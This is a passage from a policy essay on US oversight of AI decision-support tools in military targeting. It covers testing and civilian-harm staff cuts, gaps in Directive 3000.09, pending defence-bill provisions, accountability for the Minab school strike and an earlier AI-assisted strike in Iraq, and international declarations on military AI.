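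Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that cuts to Pentagon testing could get weapons to troops sooner but might remove an independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Hegseth gave two reasons for the cuts, speed and savings, and speed is the better one. The savings are about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2027, and a fault that testers miss in one large programme could easily cost more.

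The law clearly requires the office to oversee major acquisition programmes. GAO asked whether Congress should also explicitly require it to oversee others, such as classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition route. This matters for AI because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing that the law does not require.

### The civilian-protection staff

Testers can find out how often software mistakes a truck for a rocket launcher, but not whether a particular building has become a school. Checking that was the job of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation and response teams. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) describes how they helped check that proposed targets were military, drew up no-strike lists, told planners where civilians were concentrated and suggested smaller weapons. They advised commanders but could not veto a strike.

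| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff across the department | More than 160 | About a tenth of that |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 |
| Annual funding | $72.8 million (estimated need) | $11.6 million for 2026, apparently none requested for 2027 |

The department-wide staff and money figures come from Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, whose writer works for a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war. The centre's figures come from an unreleased Pentagon report that a source shared with The Intercept for *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

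The programme was already struggling before the cuts. It followed a 2022 plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four.

That month the acting head of policy and the Army secretary separately proposed abolishing the centre or greatly reducing it. Hegseth had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. Staff left or moved to other work, the steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025. An official at one combatant command said that by March 2025 it had largely given up its civilian-protection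 staff and functions. Much of the programme therefore disappeared without a published decision that anyone could challenge, although federal law requires both the centre and a civilian-casualty policy.

The Pentagon has given thinner reasons for these cuts than for those at the testing office. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement" that get in the way of winning. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the centre and the policy needed to reflect the current leadership's priorities. He argued that the department was obeying the law because it had named a senior official for civilian harm and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also requires that official to oversee compliance with the policy, and gives the centre specific tasks. The inspector general's reading is better, because under Colby's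 a centre with a handful of people and no tools would meet the law's requirements.

Software may make up for some of the loss. The centre developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to assess civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. At that rate, a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes, and one person with the assistant could produce more than a ten-person team without it. The centre also worked on a tool within Maven that gives commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment. A defence official told The Intercept that this added a "better layer of protection".

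But the 97 percent figure measures time, and there is no published comparison of accuracy. The assistant was a prototype, and it's unclear whether Central Command has it. Even with a faster tool, one person can't sit with several planning teams and question their assumptions while also investigating reports of deaths.

In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators that Central Command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing them, and that only the Minab school strike matched an American attack. He may be right that many of the others were not American, since Israel was bombing Iran too. But a weekend is very little time to assess nearly 40 cases, and the Pentagon's investigation of Minab alone has taken months.

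### Rules written for weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

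This boundary has an odd result. The directive counts pointing out possible targets to an operator among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. But if the same software runs on a planning screen in a headquarters, and staff send its list of possible targets to a ship, the directive may apply to the ship's missile but not to the software.

The usual reason for leaving decision support out of the rule is that a person still decides. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this presumption flawed, and the very short approvals that officers have described in Gaza support their view. A more practical reason to keep the rule narrow is that almost any software influences some military decision. If officials had to review every map of fuel depots, they would have less time for the tools that rank targets. Some decision support also protects civilians. In HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025),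 a policy note that is otherwise about the risks, Jessica Dorsey accepts that such tools can help prevent violations of the law.

Under Pentagon policy, military lawyers review a new weapon before the department acquires it, and they can object if the weapon is illegal. It is unsettled whether a tool that only makes recommendations needs this legal review.

The duty to take precautions in an attack does not have this gap. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), the legal researcher Natali Gbele argues that it covers the whole targeting process, whatever technology the staff use. A commander who relies on AI must therefore verify the target and assess whether the system is reliable.

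This is a sensible reading of the law, but a commander can hardly follow it alone. A headquarters cannot measure a model's error rate on the eve of a war, so it depends on testers who measured it earlier. It also depends on lawyers who are willing to object. The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth's Pentagon fired the military's top lawyers, who advise its leaders on the law of armed conflict. Their replacements may be more reluctant to give unwelcome advice.

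### Congress, inspectors and auditors

The defence act for 2026 became law in December 2025. Lawfare reports that section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them. According to LawAI, the act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, which could produce error rates for the language models inside decision-support tools. But the act does not settle how staff must check a tool's recommendation before they act on it.

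The House and Senate versions of the act for 2027 go further. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) sets out the main provisions as they stood in July.

| Provision | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Senate, section 1647 | Set requirements for human judgement, training, testing and legal review for autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, and create a record of failures |
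| Senate, section 1653 | Require regulations that keep a clear, accountable human chain of command over the use of force |
| House, section 1502 | Create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| House, section 1524 | Require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, including for AI that recommends or influences decisions on force |

None of these was law in early December 2026, and House and Senate negotiators could still change or drop them. The December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the testing office's deputy directors and on a repository for test data. GAO had raised questions about the office's leadership posts and its lack of such a repository.

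Section 1524 comes closest to closing the gap. It covers systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, including those for target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". But the Pentagon would write the new rules itself, and it could meet a general requirement for human responsibility just by having someone sign off.

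The Senate's section 1647 is more detailed but fits decision support less well. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". That definition suits a drone that can attack by itself, but a target list does not use force. The people who struck the Minab school could presumably have supervised the attack and called it off, if they had known of a reason to.

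Other parts of the section would help more. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The incident repository would include near misses, which investigators need because a long run of lucky escapes can look like a good safety record. The committee also added to the testing office's workload by having it check that these systems work in realistic conditions, in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a June 2025 report of an 80 percent cut.

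Neither chamber's bill sets a minimum time for reviewing a target or a maximum number of targets per reviewer. Just Security notes that US forces tend to resist limits on the pace of operations, and a fixed minimum review time would be unworkable for missile defence. Congress could instead require commands to report how many outdated records their reviewers catch at each pace.

A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require tests with realistic numbers of civilians present and make a named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements. In October 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill on commercial AI models already in military use. It would create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

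Inspectors general and GAO can look at what Congress cannot easily see, but they can only recommend changes. The Pentagon only partly agreed with its inspector general's two recommendations on civilian harm, and both remained unresolved when the report came out in May. The Trump administration dismissed the previous inspector general, and critics have questioned the independence of the successor, who has past ties to the administration. The civilian-harm report was nevertheless sharply critical, and the inspector general opened an evaluation of Southern Command's targeting cycle the same week.

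### Who answers for a wrong strike

Nobody can answer for an AI-assisted error until investigators know that AI was used. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) shows how hard that can be to establish. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in Iraq in February 2024 when an American strike hit a parked car a few metres away. It was one of more than 85 targets that night. That month, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally.

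When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. If the files have no place to record the use of AI, the lack of any indication is almost no evidence that it wasn't used.

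Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not covered the technology used to choose the target. This seems to conflict with what Maven's supporters told Manson, that the system tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace it. Perhaps the tags exist but nobody looks them up, or perhaps they were added after 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence, and copying that label into each strike file would take little work. The label would not prove that the software was at fault. In al-Rawi's case, the software may have identified the car correctly while people failed to see who was standing beside it.

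The commander who approves a strike has the clearest legal responsibility. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) explains that failing to take precautions violates the law of war but is not in itself a war crime. But gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. Bo thinks it would be hard to argue that the planners of the Minab strike did not at least consciously accept the risk. That seems too strong if they believed the building was part of a naval base. Bo's view would be much more convincing if commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, as Just Security says the most recent reporting indicated in July.

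In practice, American commanders seldom face more than discipline. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel and charged none with a crime. It punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a prosecution there over Minab is unlikely.

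An analyst can face discipline or a court martial for neglecting a duty. But an analyst who approves a label in a few seconds may be following orders, in which case the officer who set the pace is more to blame. That officer may have broken no specific rule, because nobody has set a minimum time for checking a label.

Whoever is responsible for the data is held least accountable when it is wrong. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence databases had not recorded the embassy's move. The CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. Commanders can therefore avoid criminal responsibility for an attack based on bad data without anyone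 else being tried for it.

The work was similarly divided in the Minab case. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated label, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplied imagery that officers were expected to consult when a record was old. Both agencies and Central Command can point to a step that someone else should have taken. Making a named official responsible for each target record would make it harder to shift blame in this way.

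The software supplier mainly risks losing business, because American courts give military contractors a great deal of protection from lawsuits. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from wartime combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also protected suppliers from claims over design faults if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Software that changes every few days might not have reasonably precise, government-approved specifications, but a claim over a wartime strike would probably fail anyway.

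According to Bo, targeting platforms let planners choose which data to use and have functions that flag old data. If Maven had such a function in February 2026 and staff ignored it or switched it off, the military was at fault. If the warning was missing or easy to overlook, Palantir shares the blame, even if no court would hold it liable.

The model's developer is one step further removed from the strike. In a June 2026 court filing, the Pentagon's AI chief swore that xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, about one every three minutes. The statement does not establish what Grok did for any single target. A family suing the developer would need secret logs to connect a particular answer to a particular missile, and would then face the same legal protection for wartime combat. Suppliers' usage policies are a weak check because developers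 usually cannot see what their military customers do.

The state also has obligations under international law. If it violates the laws of war, it must compensate the victims, investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). But victims have few ways to enforce this. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence that did not mention how he died. His brother told Airwars that they got no payment.

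### International declarations

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, but it covers decision support because its definition of AI includes software that generates recommendations. It also asks states to train users to guard against automation bias. If the Pentagon had followed it closely, Maven's operators would have had a standard course before every command was using the system.

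States at the United Nations have mostly concentrated on autonomous weapons. A General Assembly resolution in December 2024 addressed military AI more broadly and affirmed that international law applies to it, but set no specific limits on decision support. Before states discussed the subject again in June 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that decision support can weaken the human judgement that obeying the law depends on, and that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall as states accept this. A summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 produced another non-binding declaration, which neither the United States nor China endorsed.

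The two countries have since made a narrower commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). This could be valuable for nuclear weapons, where a machine launching by itself would be catastrophic. It may change very little for ordinary targeting, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name is still involved in the decision. A promise about how long people spend on each target would mean much more, but neither government could easily check whether the other kept it.
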